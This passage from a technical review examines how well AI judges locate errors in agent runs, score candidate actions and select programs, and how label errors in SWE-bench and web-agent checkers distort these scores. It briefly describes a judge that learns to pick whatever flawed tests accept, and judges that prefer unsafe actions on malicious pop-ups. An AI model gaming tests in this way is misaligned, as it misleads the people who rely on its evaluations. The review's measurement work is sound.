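Models score much higher on Who&When Pro, a larger successor. Its makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept those that then failed. *ReCast* (2026) reports a total of 12,326 runs. The labels are more certain because the makers know where each error is and that the run succeeded without it. On 300 text runs from this set, Deng and colleagues' models found the exact step 68–72% of the time just by reading the whole log, and DeFA reached 80.3% with GLM-5.2.

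But an inserted error can stand out from the text around it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found such surface cues in Who&When Pro. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted errors with natural failures, a classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, doing better on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones. This suggests that many inserted errors can be found without understanding how one turn led to another. Scores on natural failures are therefore a better guide to how a critic will do on a real agent's mistakes.

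### Information that the answer leaves out

Zheng and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to test whether models contain more information about the faulty step than their answers show. They report a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. With the best of three prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, found the exact step in 14.3% of short runs, while a probe found it in 47.6%.

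The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on labeled runs from the same benchmark. They may have learned patterns in the labels, such as where in a run mistakes usually occur, that a prompted model could not learn. An intervention called grafting provides more convincing evidence. It takes a vote among the attention heads that tend to focus on the faulty step and uses the result to steer the heads that most affect the answer. This raised Qwen's own accuracy on short runs to 30.2%. But choosing the heads also required labeled runs, and none of the seven models in these experiments had more than 7 billion parameters.

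### Listing every error in a run

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) asks the judge to find all the errors in a run, whether or not they caused it to fail. Its 148 runs come from SWE-bench Lite and GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. Each run's record consists of spans, which are entries for single operations such as a model or tool call.

Four annotators experienced in software engineering marked 841 errors for TRAIL, recording the span, category, evidence, description and likely impact of each. In one coding run, for example, the agent meant to print the first 20 entries of a list of files but printed the first 20 characters. Almost 42% of the errors were formatting mistakes or failures to follow instructions, and many had little impact. A critic could therefore find many of the errors without finding the one that made the run fail.

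The judge has to name the exact span. Joint accuracy also requires the right category of error. The judges and the annotators separately rated each agent's reliability from 1 to 5. The last column shows the correlation between their ratings, where a correlation of 1 would be perfect.

| Judge, on GAIA runs | Location accuracy | Joint accuracy | Correlation with people's reliability ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
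| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.6% | 18.3% | 0.59 |
| o3 | 53.5% | 9.2% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.2% | 10.0% | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.4% | 4.7% | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7% | 2.8% | 0.41 |
| o1 | 4.0% | 1.3% | 0.50 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall ratings of runs were the closest to human ratings, but it was less than half as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Pro at locating errors. The ratings of o1 and o3 matched human ratings about equally well, although o3 was more than ten times as accurate as o1 at locating errors. These results are the most direct evidence that judging a run and locating its errors are different abilities. A developer who chose a critic by its overall ratings would pick Claude 3.7 Sonnet and get much less accurate error reports than Gemini 2.5 Pro would give.

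Scores on the coding runs were lower still. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best location accuracy, 23.8%, and the best joint accuracy, 5.0%. The average record was more than 600,000 tokens long, and o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not take the full input. The coding split has only about 30 runs, and its agent had extra instructions, such as limits on output length, meant to provoke errors. All the judges date from spring 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do in late 2026.

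More reasoning helped o3 locate errors but did not always help it describe them correctly. Its location accuracy on GAIA rose from 33.1% at low effort to 53.5% at high effort, but its joint accuracy was highest at medium effort, at 10.4%.

A critic may name the right step but explain the fault badly. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests this by having GPT-5.1 compare a critic's explanation and proposed correction with a reference, and rate them from 1 to 10. Replacing GPT-5.1 with GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 left the ranking of critics almost unchanged, so the ranking is less likely to depend on which model does the rating. However, all three could still rate the same plausible but wrong explanation highly.

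### Choosing between possible next steps

Judges that guide a run have an easier task, because they compare a few possible actions at one point. Kim and colleagues' WebRewardBench gives the judge a user's instruction, the current web page and five possible actions. A human expert chose one of the actions, and the other four are rejected alternatives. The benchmark has 707 such cases from Mind2Web, a collection of human demonstrations on websites, and 69 from WebArena.

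Step accuracy is the share of steps at which the judge scores the expert's action highest. Trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks in which the judge does so at every step. If its errors were independent, a judge that is right on 90% of steps would get every step of a ten-step task right only 35% of the time. Trajectory accuracy makes sense for a search that can't undo its actions, but it also penalizes a judge for preferring a different action that would have worked.

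Kim and colleagues trained their own judge, Web-Shepherd, on about 40,000 comparisons of steps. It turns the instruction into a checklist of subgoals. At each step it writes feedback, then labels each subgoal complete, in progress or not complete. The score for a subgoal is the probability of "yes" (complete) plus half the probability of "in progress", and the action's score is the average over the checklist.

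With text input and a checklist, the 8-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd reached a trajectory accuracy of 85% on the WebArena tasks, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. The WebArena scores are spaced in steps of five points, which suggests only about 20 tasks. On the three parts of Mind2Web, Web-Shepherd scored 51–61% and GPT-4o 5–12%. Web-Shepherd had an advantage because it was trained on data that the same team built in a similar way to the test data.

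*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of agents. It is unrelated to the similarly named AgentRewardBench of Lù and colleagues. It has 1,136 pairs of responses to a single step, covering perception, planning and safety. In one pair, both responses give coordinates for the "Sign In" link on a screenshot of a shop, and the judge has to choose the more accurate one. Other tasks involve travel planning, household robots and driving.

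Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best average, 61.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Judges did better on planning, where GPT-4o scored 73.2%, but safety lowered their averages. In pairs about web pages with malicious pop-ups, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right response only 15% of the time and GPT-4o 17.5%. They usually preferred the unsafe response, so using them to guide an agent could make it less safe than choosing at random. The tested models all date from 2024, but the judges in *CUARewardBench* also had trouble with single steps.

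### Whether better step judges lead to more successful runs

Kim and colleagues tested their judges in a search on 165 WebArena tasks. At every step the agent proposed five actions, and the system carried out the one the judge scored highest. The second column of the table gives each judge's trajectory accuracy on the WebArena part of WebRewardBench, with text input.

| Judge | Benchmark accuracy | Tasks solved by GPT-4o mini agent | Tasks solved by GPT-4o agent |
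|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, no checklist | 5% | 15.8% | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini, with checklist | 15% | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 60% | 32.1% | 37.0% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 85% | 34.5% | 39.4% |

Judges with higher benchmark scores led to more solved tasks. The best judge raised the weaker agent's success rate by 10.9 percentage points, or 18 tasks. However, moving from a judge that scored 60% on the benchmark to one that scored 85% added only four solved tasks with either agent, which could easily be chance.

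Compared with using no judge, a poor judge (GPT-4o mini with a checklist) left the weaker agent's success rate almost unchanged but lowered the stronger agent's by about five points. An agent's first choice is often good, so a judge that replaces it has to be right more often than the agent was. The same judge can therefore help one agent and harm another, which a benchmark with fixed pairs can't show.

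Men and colleagues ran a different kind of search on 100 VisualWebArena tasks. Their system keeps a list of pages to explore, always continues from the one with the highest score, and goes back when a path starts to look worse. With GPT-4o as the agent and five judges, the judges' scores on Agent-RewardBench had a correlation of 0.981 with task success.

Five judges are too few to establish such a strong relationship. By the usual approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.73 to almost 1. The five were also general models of very different strength, from GPT-4o to the small Phi-3.5-vision, so a test of almost any ability might have ranked them in a similar order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was strong at planning and very weak on safety, would have been more informative, but it wasn't among the five.

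### Feeding the explanation back

Choosing among actions uses only a judge's scores. Kim and colleagues also tested the judge's written feedback by having the GPT-4o mini agent revise any action that scored lower than the previous step. With feedback from the larger Web-Shepherd, success rose from 23.6% to 27.9%, or seven more tasks out of 165. This gain is weak evidence on its own, and it is smaller than the gain from choosing among five actions with the same judge. Zhou and colleagues' JETTS benchmark includes a similar refinement task for single responses.

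Deng and colleagues used critiques to improve later attempts at other tasks. They added DeFA's diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a method that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. Accuracy on new tasks was 6–15 points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis. DeFA names the exact step in only about half of natural failures, so a roughly correct diagnosis may be enough for writing general advice. Repairing a particular run takes more precision, because the agent has to change the step that was wrong.

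## Errors in the labels that judges are scored against

A judge's accuracy on a benchmark is the share of labels it matches, so a correct verdict counts as an error when the label is wrong.

Labels for programs and code patches usually come from unit tests. These tests often check too little, so an incorrect program passes. They can also reject a correct program because it lacks details that the task never mentioned. For web and desktop agents, a rule-based checker compares the agent's answer or the final state of the machine with an expected value, and it tends to reject valid results that its author didn't foresee. Human experts can recognize such results, but they sometimes overlook details or disagree about what a vague task requires.

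### How wrong labels change a score

Suppose a judge is right with probability A and each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the judge. The judge matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e

If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a judge that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and a perfect judge scores 90%. Label errors multiply the gap between two judges' scores by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. With a tenth of the labels wrong, two judges that are right 90% and 85% of the time would score 82% and 78%, and researchers would need roughly twice as many test cases to tell them apart.

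A judge's mistakes may be related to the mistakes in the labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a judge that is right 90% of the time could score anywhere from 80%, if it never makes the same mistakes as the labels, to 100%, if it always does. Shared mistakes are likely when a bug is hard to see, because both the judge and the person who wrote the tests may miss it. A score above 90% therefore doesn't prove that the labels are good.

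In a benchmark of pairs, such as CodeJudgeBench, which takes its labels from LiveCodeBench's tests, a wrong label usually lowers a judge's score by less. Both programs are incorrect if the one labeled correct has an undetected bug, and both are correct if the tests wrongly rejected the other. Either way, the pair has no right answer, and a judge that guesses will match the label half the time. If a tenth of the pairs had this fault, a perfect judge would score about 95%.

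Label errors often run mostly in one direction, and the direction determines which measure they distort. Weak tests label some incorrect programs as correct, which lowers a perfect judge's measured recall because it rejects those programs. Over-strict tests label some correct programs as incorrect, which raises a perfect judge's measured false positive rate because it accepts them. Over-strict tests are therefore the greater problem when choosing a judge to select from many attempts, where the false positive rate matters most.

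### Incorrect patches that pass the tests

*EvalPlus* (Liu et al., 2023), an early response to weak tests, extended the tests of HumanEval and MBPP using language models and automatic changes to existing inputs. More recent work has looked at weak tests in SWE-bench.

One SWE-bench issue is a request for a curve-fitting function that can handle missing data. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the benchmark's test removes values from both inputs at once. One agent's patch passed this test but raised an error when only one input had missing values.

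To find more such cases, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra tests and ran them on both the agents' patches and the developers' own fix. They then checked by hand the cases where the two behaved differently. In SWE-bench Verified, 26 of the 500 issues had inadequate tests. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those issues, and 92 of them were wrong. Other patches had passed because the script that reads the test log misread some results, for example when one result ran over two lines. Across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, they found 345 wrong patches that had counted as passes.

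*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined passing patches from three agent systems. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to look for differences in behavior between each patch and the developers' fix, and found differences for 29.6% of the passing patches.

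Patches that behave differently can still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 such patches and found 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide the other 51 from the issue and the project. One of these let users save a figure to a file, as the issue required, but the figure lost access to its drawing canvas when reloaded. The issue doesn't specify whether a reloaded figure should keep that access.

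From this sample, they estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches are incorrect. Counting the undecided patches as incorrect would raise the figure to about 31%. Even at 11%, a perfect judge would have a measured recall of 89%, because it would reject patches that the benchmark labels correct. The three systems solved 53–62% of the issues by the benchmark's count, so the share of incorrect patches may differ for the stronger agents of 2026.

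### Correct patches that fail the tests

The strongest evidence of over-strict tests comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

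In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details. One test for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imports a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour missing from the description. For example, one task describes a single bug in a mathematics function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

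The audit covered problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. If a test rejects every attempt at a problem, a benchmark of pairs will leave that problem out because it has no passing program to include. Problems where an attempt passes by luck do more harm. Two patches may fix the pylint issue equally well, but only the one with the expected function name gets the label "correct", and a judge can't tell from the issue which one that is.

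A judge that has memorized the original fix could match a label that depends on a function name without being any better at assessing code. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce fixes or descriptions of some tasks from memory.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

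Some tests are too strict, and others check too little. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers named tests that check too little as the most common issue. In the review with AI agents, that figure was 4.1%, so even careful reviewers disagree about which tests are too weak. Adjusting a judge's score for label errors would require knowing how often the tests reject correct solutions and how often they accept wrong ones.

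### Patches that maintainers would not merge

A project might reject a patch that passes good tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review agents' patches without telling them who had written each one. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

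That figure already allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. The agents used models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work.

Only some of the rejections are evidence of wrong labels. Maintainers rejected some patches for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, but others only for poor style. A patch with poor style can still behave correctly, which is what unit tests measure. A judge that rejects it would lose points on a benchmark built from tests, even if the maintainers agreed with the judge.

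The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a failed patch on only one issue. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because a patch can fail an unfair test and still not be good enough to merge. OpenAI selected problems that o3 often failed and asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would accept.

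### Rule-based checkers compared with experts

One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The checker requires the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejects a full sentence that names the park correctly. Because of errors like this, the rule-based checkers in the five benchmarks that Lù and colleagues used accepted only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. Of the runs the checkers accepted, 83.8% had succeeded.

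On WebArena, the checker gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 25.6% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 29.5%. The experts gave the GPT-4o agent 42.3% and rated it above the Qwen2.5-VL agent. The GPT-4o judge, like the checker, rated the Qwen2.5-VL agent higher.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that checkers had marked as failures, 93 from AgentRewardBench and the other 57 from OSWorld. Two language models labeled every run. Two groups of people then independently reviewed all the runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed.

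In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had completed the task and the checker was wrong. In another 7 (4.7%), the task was impossible or the environment prevented the agent from completing it. The table combines these two causes in its last column.

| Benchmark | Checker's precision against experts | Checker's recall against experts | Wrong failure verdicts found by Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
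| WorkArena | 100% | 91.9% | 0 of 24 |
| VisualWebArena | 85.2% | 58.2% | 3 of 23 |
| WorkArena++ | 83.3% | 38.5% | not reported |
| WebArena | 79.0% | 53.8% | 5 of 23 |
| AssistantBench | 25.0% | 12.5% | 5 of 23 |
| OSWorld | not tested | not tested | 10 of 57 |

The checkers did best on WorkArena, where they read specific records and fields in ServiceNow, while WebArena's checker often has to match an answer in free text. On AssistantBench, all five wrong verdicts came from broken tasks, where agents ran into search engines that didn't work or bot-detection tests. OSWorld also had an impossible task, which asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

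The samples are small, but the two studies agree where they can be compared. Lù and colleagues' percentages imply that about 24% of WebArena's failure verdicts and 15% of VisualWebArena's were wrong, close to the 22% and 13% in the later audit. Both studies drew on the same collection of runs, so their agreement supports their labeling more than it shows how common such errors are elsewhere.

Dong and colleagues also found that, without screenshots, the two language-model reviewers detected 8 and 6 of these checker errors instead of 14 and 10. The audit sampled only recorded failures, so it did not cover failed runs that checkers accepted.

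### How often experts agree

AgentRewardBench avoids the checkers' errors by using expert labels, but its experts agreed with each other 89.3% of the time, so some of their labels are probably wrong too. If two experts make independent mistakes at the same rate e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 89.3% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 5.7% for each expert.

At that error rate, a perfect judge would match a single expert's labels about 94% of the time. A judge that scored 90% would actually be right about 95% of the time, and roughly half of its apparent mistakes would be errors in the labels. Comparing judges by small differences near 90% makes little sense unless the benchmark is very large or has better labels.

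The 5.7% is uncertain. The experts discussed ambiguous runs until they agreed on a label, which should make the final labels more accurate. But two experts who misunderstand a task in the same way will agree on a wrong label. The agreement rate was also measured on at most about 100 WebArena runs, which gives it a margin of error of about six points either way. Agreement may be lower on the long office tasks of WorkArena++.

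Label errors make it especially hard to measure judges that rarely accept failed runs. In Subramanian's retest, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted about 6 of 200 runs labeled as failures, a false positive rate of 3%. But at an error rate of 5.7%, about five of those 200 runs would actually have succeeded, so some of the six acceptances may have been correct. The benchmark therefore can't reliably distinguish an actual false positive rate of 3% from one of 1%, although for an agent that succeeds on 30% of attempts, that improvement would raise the highest success rate selection could reach from 89% to 96%.

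### What label errors do to a ranking of judges

Independent label errors that are equally likely in both directions bring judges' measured accuracies closer together, but with enough test cases the ranking by accuracy would still be right. One-sided errors can reverse the ranking.

The next table shows this for four made-up judges of web runs. It uses the overall error rates of the checkers in AgentRewardBench and assumes that 27% of runs succeed, the share those results imply. The lenient and strict judges make mistakes independently of the checker, while the last judge always gives the checker's verdict.

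| Judge | Recall | False positive rate | True accuracy | Accuracy measured by the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% | 85% |
| Lenient | 95% | 10% | 91% | 78% |
| Strict | 65% | 3% | 88% | 82% |
| Copy of the checker | 56% | 4% | 85% | 100% |

The checker wrongly marks many successful runs as failures, so judges lose points for accepting them. The least accurate judge gets a perfect score, and the strict judge scores higher than the lenient one. Someone who trusted these scores would pick the strict judge even for a system that makes only two attempts, where the lenient judge would choose better.

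When Yu and colleagues corrected the labels for SWE-bench, 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard and 40.9% of those on the Lite leaderboard changed rank. These leaderboards rank agents, and the effect on judges could be larger or smaller, depending on how closely the judges' mistakes match those of the tests.

A selection experiment doesn't solve the problem of label errors if it grades the chosen attempts with the same tests or rules that produced the benchmark's labels. A judge that has learned to pick whatever those tests accept would do well on both the benchmark and the experiment, even if users got no more working programs. Stronger tests or expert review of the chosen attempts would show whether more of them work.

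## Experiments in which judges select among short programs

In a selection experiment, a judge picks one of several programs, and the experimenters count how many problems the picked programs solve. This is closer to how judges are used in practice than matching labels on prepared pairs. Zhou and colleagues ran such experiments in JETTS (Judge Evaluation for Test-Time Scaling), with ten judges and eight generators. On code, most of the judges did worse on average than a system that kept the generator's most probable response.

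### How JETTS measures a judge

Six of the eight generators in JETTS wrote programs: two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, plus two small coding models. The problems came from HumanEval+ (164 problems) and MBPP+ (378), which use the enlarged test suites from EvalPlus, and from BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 harder Python tasks. JETTS also has five sets of mathematics and instruction-following tasks. The judges were all models trained specifically for judging, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

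Each generator wrote ten responses per problem, one by greedy decoding (taking the most probable token at every step) and nine by sampling. Most of the judges compared the responses in pairs, with each pair presented in both orders. If the verdict changed with the order, each response got half a point. Picking one program out of ten this way took 90 calls to the judge.

The measure, normalized helpfulness, is

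h = (judge − greedy) / (oracle − greedy)

where each term is a success rate. A judge that always picks a correct response when one exists gets 1, and a judge that does no better than the greedy response gets 0. For example, the greedy programs of Llama 3.1 70B solved 75.6% of HumanEval+, and the oracle would have solved 90.9%. The picks of Skywork-Critic 70B, one of the two best judges, solved 79.3%, so h was 3.7/15.2, or 0.24. On BigCodeBench, the same judge and generator scored 43.5%, with 45.4% for greedy and 62.6% for the oracle, so h was −0.11.

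A judge with a negative h can still choose better than chance. A random pick from the ten BigCodeBench programs would have succeeded only 41.9% of the time, because Llama's sampled programs were worse on average than its greedy one. The judge's picks did better than that, but not as well as the greedy program. Averaged over all of JETTS, random picking has an h of −0.19. The greedy baseline is stricter than the single-attempt success rate that other selection experiments often use, and it's the right one for a developer who could take the greedy response without paying for a judge.

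### Choosing among ten complete programs

The next table shows the results on BigCodeBench for five generators and the two sizes of Skywork-Critic.

| Generator | Greedy | Random pick | 8B judge | 70B judge | Oracle | h of 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 28.0% | 33.2% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 34.9% | 32.5% | 38.4% | 40.1% | 58.9% | 0.22 |
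| Qwen 2.5 32B | 45.5% | 44.7% | 45.3% | 46.8% | 65.2% | 0.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 46.7% | 46.3% | 47.5% | 47.3% | 60.2% | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.4% | 41.9% | 42.9% | 43.5% | 62.6% | −0.11 |

Selection by the 70B judge raised the share of problems solved by about 5 percentage points for the two weakest generators, hardly changed it for the Qwen models and lowered it for Llama 70B. None of the other judges or reward models beat Llama 70B's greedy programs either, and the best of them reached 43.9%.

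Skywork-Critic 70B was unusually good and helped small generators, but weaker judges bring average helpfulness on code below zero. With Llama 8B as the generator, the programs that Prometheus-2 7B picked solved 26.2% of BigCodeBench, less than random picks would have. Zhou and colleagues also compared the size of each judge with the size of each generator. Judges that were larger relative to the generator helped more on mathematics, but relative size made no difference on code, where average helpfulness was negative at every ratio.

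Training a model as a judge sometimes made it worse at choosing code. An ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to judge DeepSeek-Coder's programs on MBPP+, chose programs that solved 65.9% of the problems. The best of nine specially trained judges reached 64.0%, and the programs DeepSeek-Coder produced by greedy decoding solved 66.1%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that judge training mostly makes models better at assessing how well a response follows instructions. Giving SFR-Judge 8B, one of Salesforce's own judges, a prompt about code correctness didn't help.

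Rating each response separately from 1 to 5 takes only ten calls, but the judges were too lenient, often giving the top score to a large share of the ten responses and sometimes to all of them. The result could range from very poor to nearly as good as the oracle's, depending on which of the tied responses the system chose. Pairwise judging did better on every dataset except MBPP+, where both methods did worse than the greedy response.

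The averages also need some caution, because h can vary widely when the headroom is small. On HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 142 problems with its greedy programs and would have solved 154 with the oracle's selections. With programs selected by the best of three reward models, it solved 135, seven fewer than with greedy programs, which gives an h of −0.58. JETTS weights each combination of generator and dataset equally, so these seven problems affect the average as much as about 130 would on BigCodeBench with the same generator. The number of solved problems is a better basis than average h for deciding whether a judge is worth its cost.

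### A four-point difference on RewardBench

The 8B and 70B versions of Skywork-Critic score only about 4 percentage points apart on RewardBench, a widely used set of response pairs for testing judges. But when choosing among ten responses in JETTS, the 8B version achieved 3.9% of the available improvement and the 70B version achieved 17.7%.

| Judge | Choosing among ten (h) | Line-by-line search (h) | Revision (ratio) |
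|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 | – |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.951 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 | – |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.941 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | −0.100 | 0.976 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | −0.021 | 0.996 |
| Best reward model | 0.113 | 0.195 | – |
| Random pick | −0.193 | −0.139 | – |

Zhou and colleagues think the way RewardBench pairs its responses is part of the reason. The two responses in a pair come from different generators, so a judge can often pick the better one by its style or formatting. In best-of-n selection, all the candidates come from one generator and look alike, so the judge has to choose mostly by whether the answer is right.

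A small difference in scores near the top of a scale can also mean a large difference in errors. A judge that improves from 90% to 94% makes 40% fewer errors, and a judge in a best-of-n system has many chances to err. Judges' scores on the two benchmarks tended to rise together, so RewardBench was of some use as a guide. Its main failing was that it didn't show how far the small judges lagged behind the large ones.

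The figures in the table average over mathematics, instruction following and code. On BigCodeBench alone, the 70B Skywork-Critic beat the 8B version by 4 points when Llama 8B generated the programs, but the 8B version did slightly better when Qwen 72B generated them. The difference between 0.039 and 0.177 is therefore good evidence that RewardBench can fail to show a gap between judges, but not that the larger judge will be better for every code generator.

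### Judging a program line by line

A judge can also guide a generator while the generator is still writing a program. JETTS does this with beam search, in which the generator writes ten possible first lines and the judge keeps the best five. The generator then writes two possible next lines for each, and the judge again keeps the best five. This repeats until the programs are finished, and the judge then picks one.

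Using a judge to guide a generator line by line takes many more calls than judging finished programs, and on code it usually worked less well. When Skywork-Critic 70B chose among DeepSeek-Coder's complete programs on BigCodeBench, it raised the success rate from 34.9% to 40.1%. When it guided the same generator line by line, the rate rose only from 35.0% to 36.2%. Even so, it was the only judge that improved code results significantly in the line-by-line search, and smaller judges made them worse on average.

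One likely reason is that nobody had trained these judges on unfinished programs. The first few lines may also contain too little information, since a correct program and a faulty one can begin the same way. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried a variant called lookahead, which completes each partial program before the judge sees it. On code, this helped five judges and hurt the other five. It tended to help judges that were good at choosing among finished programs and to hurt weaker ones.

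A process reward model, which is trained to score single steps, produced the best results in the search. It had only 7 billion parameters and was trained only on mathematics, yet it did better on code than most judges of a similar size. In this kind of search, training a judge to score single steps may therefore matter more than its size or its knowledge of programming.

Across generators and datasets, judges that chose well among finished responses also tended to guide the search well. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing judges with the reranking test instead of the search, since the test takes less compute.

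### Revising a program from a critique

In the third task, the generator begins with its greedy response. The judge gives it a score and a written explanation, and the generator either revises the response or replies that it needs no revision. After up to nine rounds, the judge picks one of the versions. Since the generator writes at most ten responses, generation takes no more compute than in best-of-ten selection.

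Revision is worthwhile only if it beats both the greedy response and selection among ten independent responses. JETTS divides the success rate after revision by the rate for each alternative and reports the lower ratio, so a ratio above 1 would mean that revision beat both. No judge's ratio reached 1, and revision did not clearly beat both on any dataset.

The next table shows SFR-Judge 70B on BigCodeBench.

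| Generator | Greedy | Pick after revisions | Oracle over revisions | Pick from ten samples | Oracle over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 34.8% | 38.0% | 36.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 45.5% | 45.7% | 47.2% | 47.7% | 65.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 46.7% | 47.3% | 48.2% | 47.5% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.4% | 45.1% | 46.4% | 42.6% | 62.6% |

For three generators, revision beat the greedy response, and choosing among independent samples beat revision. For Llama 70B, the greedy response did best, followed by revision and then choosing among samples.

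The main problem, shown in the two oracle columns, is that even an ideal selector could have solved only 38.0% of the tasks with Llama 8B's revised programs, compared with 56.8% with independent ones. Most revisions stayed close to the first attempt and seldom turned a failure into a success, and the generators often stopped revising early. Independent attempts can fail in different ways, which gives a judge more to choose from.

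Some critiques led to worse results. On MBPP+, Llama 8B's greedy programs solved 54.5% of the problems, but after revisions guided by SFR-Judge 8B, the versions the judge picked solved only 46.3%. Picking the best version for each problem would have solved 59.3%, so the critiques had led to some useful changes that the judge didn't select.

Themis 8B, a judge unrelated to the code benchmark of that name, had the highest ratio, 0.996, but this is no evidence that its critiques were good, because they hardly changed anything. On BigCodeBench with Qwen 32B, the first response, the last revision, the judge's pick and the oracle all solved 45.53% of the tasks. JETTS also measured Themis against a weaker form of selection, because Themis can't compare pairs.

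Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 critiques and found two common mistakes. Some judges praised the style of a wrong answer and missed the error. In one case, the generator was asked how many squares in a 5 × 5 grid contain the centre and answered 14 instead of 19. SFR-Judge 70B called the counting accurate and praised the clear steps, so the generator did not change its answer. Other judges criticized minor style issues in correct answers, which led to pointless revisions and sometimes to new errors.

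The judge was wrong in both cases, and a generator can do little with a wrong critique, so these mistakes don't show that critiques are useless in general. The judges in JETTS date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model. Reasoning models did much better than other models on CodeJudgeBench's pairs, which suggests that newer judges would choose better. JETTS's success rates are therefore weak evidence about what a judge can do in late 2026.

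### Five candidates on CodeJudgeBench

CodeJudgeBench includes a small experiment that does use reasoning models. For each problem, Jiang and colleagues took five programs from the same generator and paired each correct program with every incorrect one. The judge got credit only if it preferred the correct program in every comparison. They varied the order of the programs to limit the effect of position bias.

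The next table uses figures from the 2025 preprint. Its second column gives each judge's accuracy on the benchmark's ordinary code-generation pairs.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Five programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Five programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 42.5% | 81.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2% | 44.3% | 73.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 37.5% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.9% | 34.8% | 66.8% |
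| AceReason-14B | 72.9% | 29.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.4% | 37.2% | 65.2% |
| RM-R1-32B | 65.8% | 39.4% | 51.0% |

Judges with high pairwise accuracy mostly did well here too. One exception was AceReason-14B, which almost matched Qwen3-14B on ordinary pairs but was 7 points behind it on Gemini's programs and 4 points behind on Claude's. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to AceReason's position bias.

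RM-R1-32B was 9 points behind Qwen3-32B on ordinary pairs, which come from seven generators, but almost 5 points ahead when choosing among five programs by Gemini. Most of this change comes from whose programs the judges saw, so it is weak evidence that pairwise accuracy and selection are different abilities. On pairs by Gemini alone, with the whole response shown, RM-R1 was only 2 points behind, at 65.2% compared with 67.2%. On Claude's programs, RM-R1 was well behind both on pairs and on five candidates.

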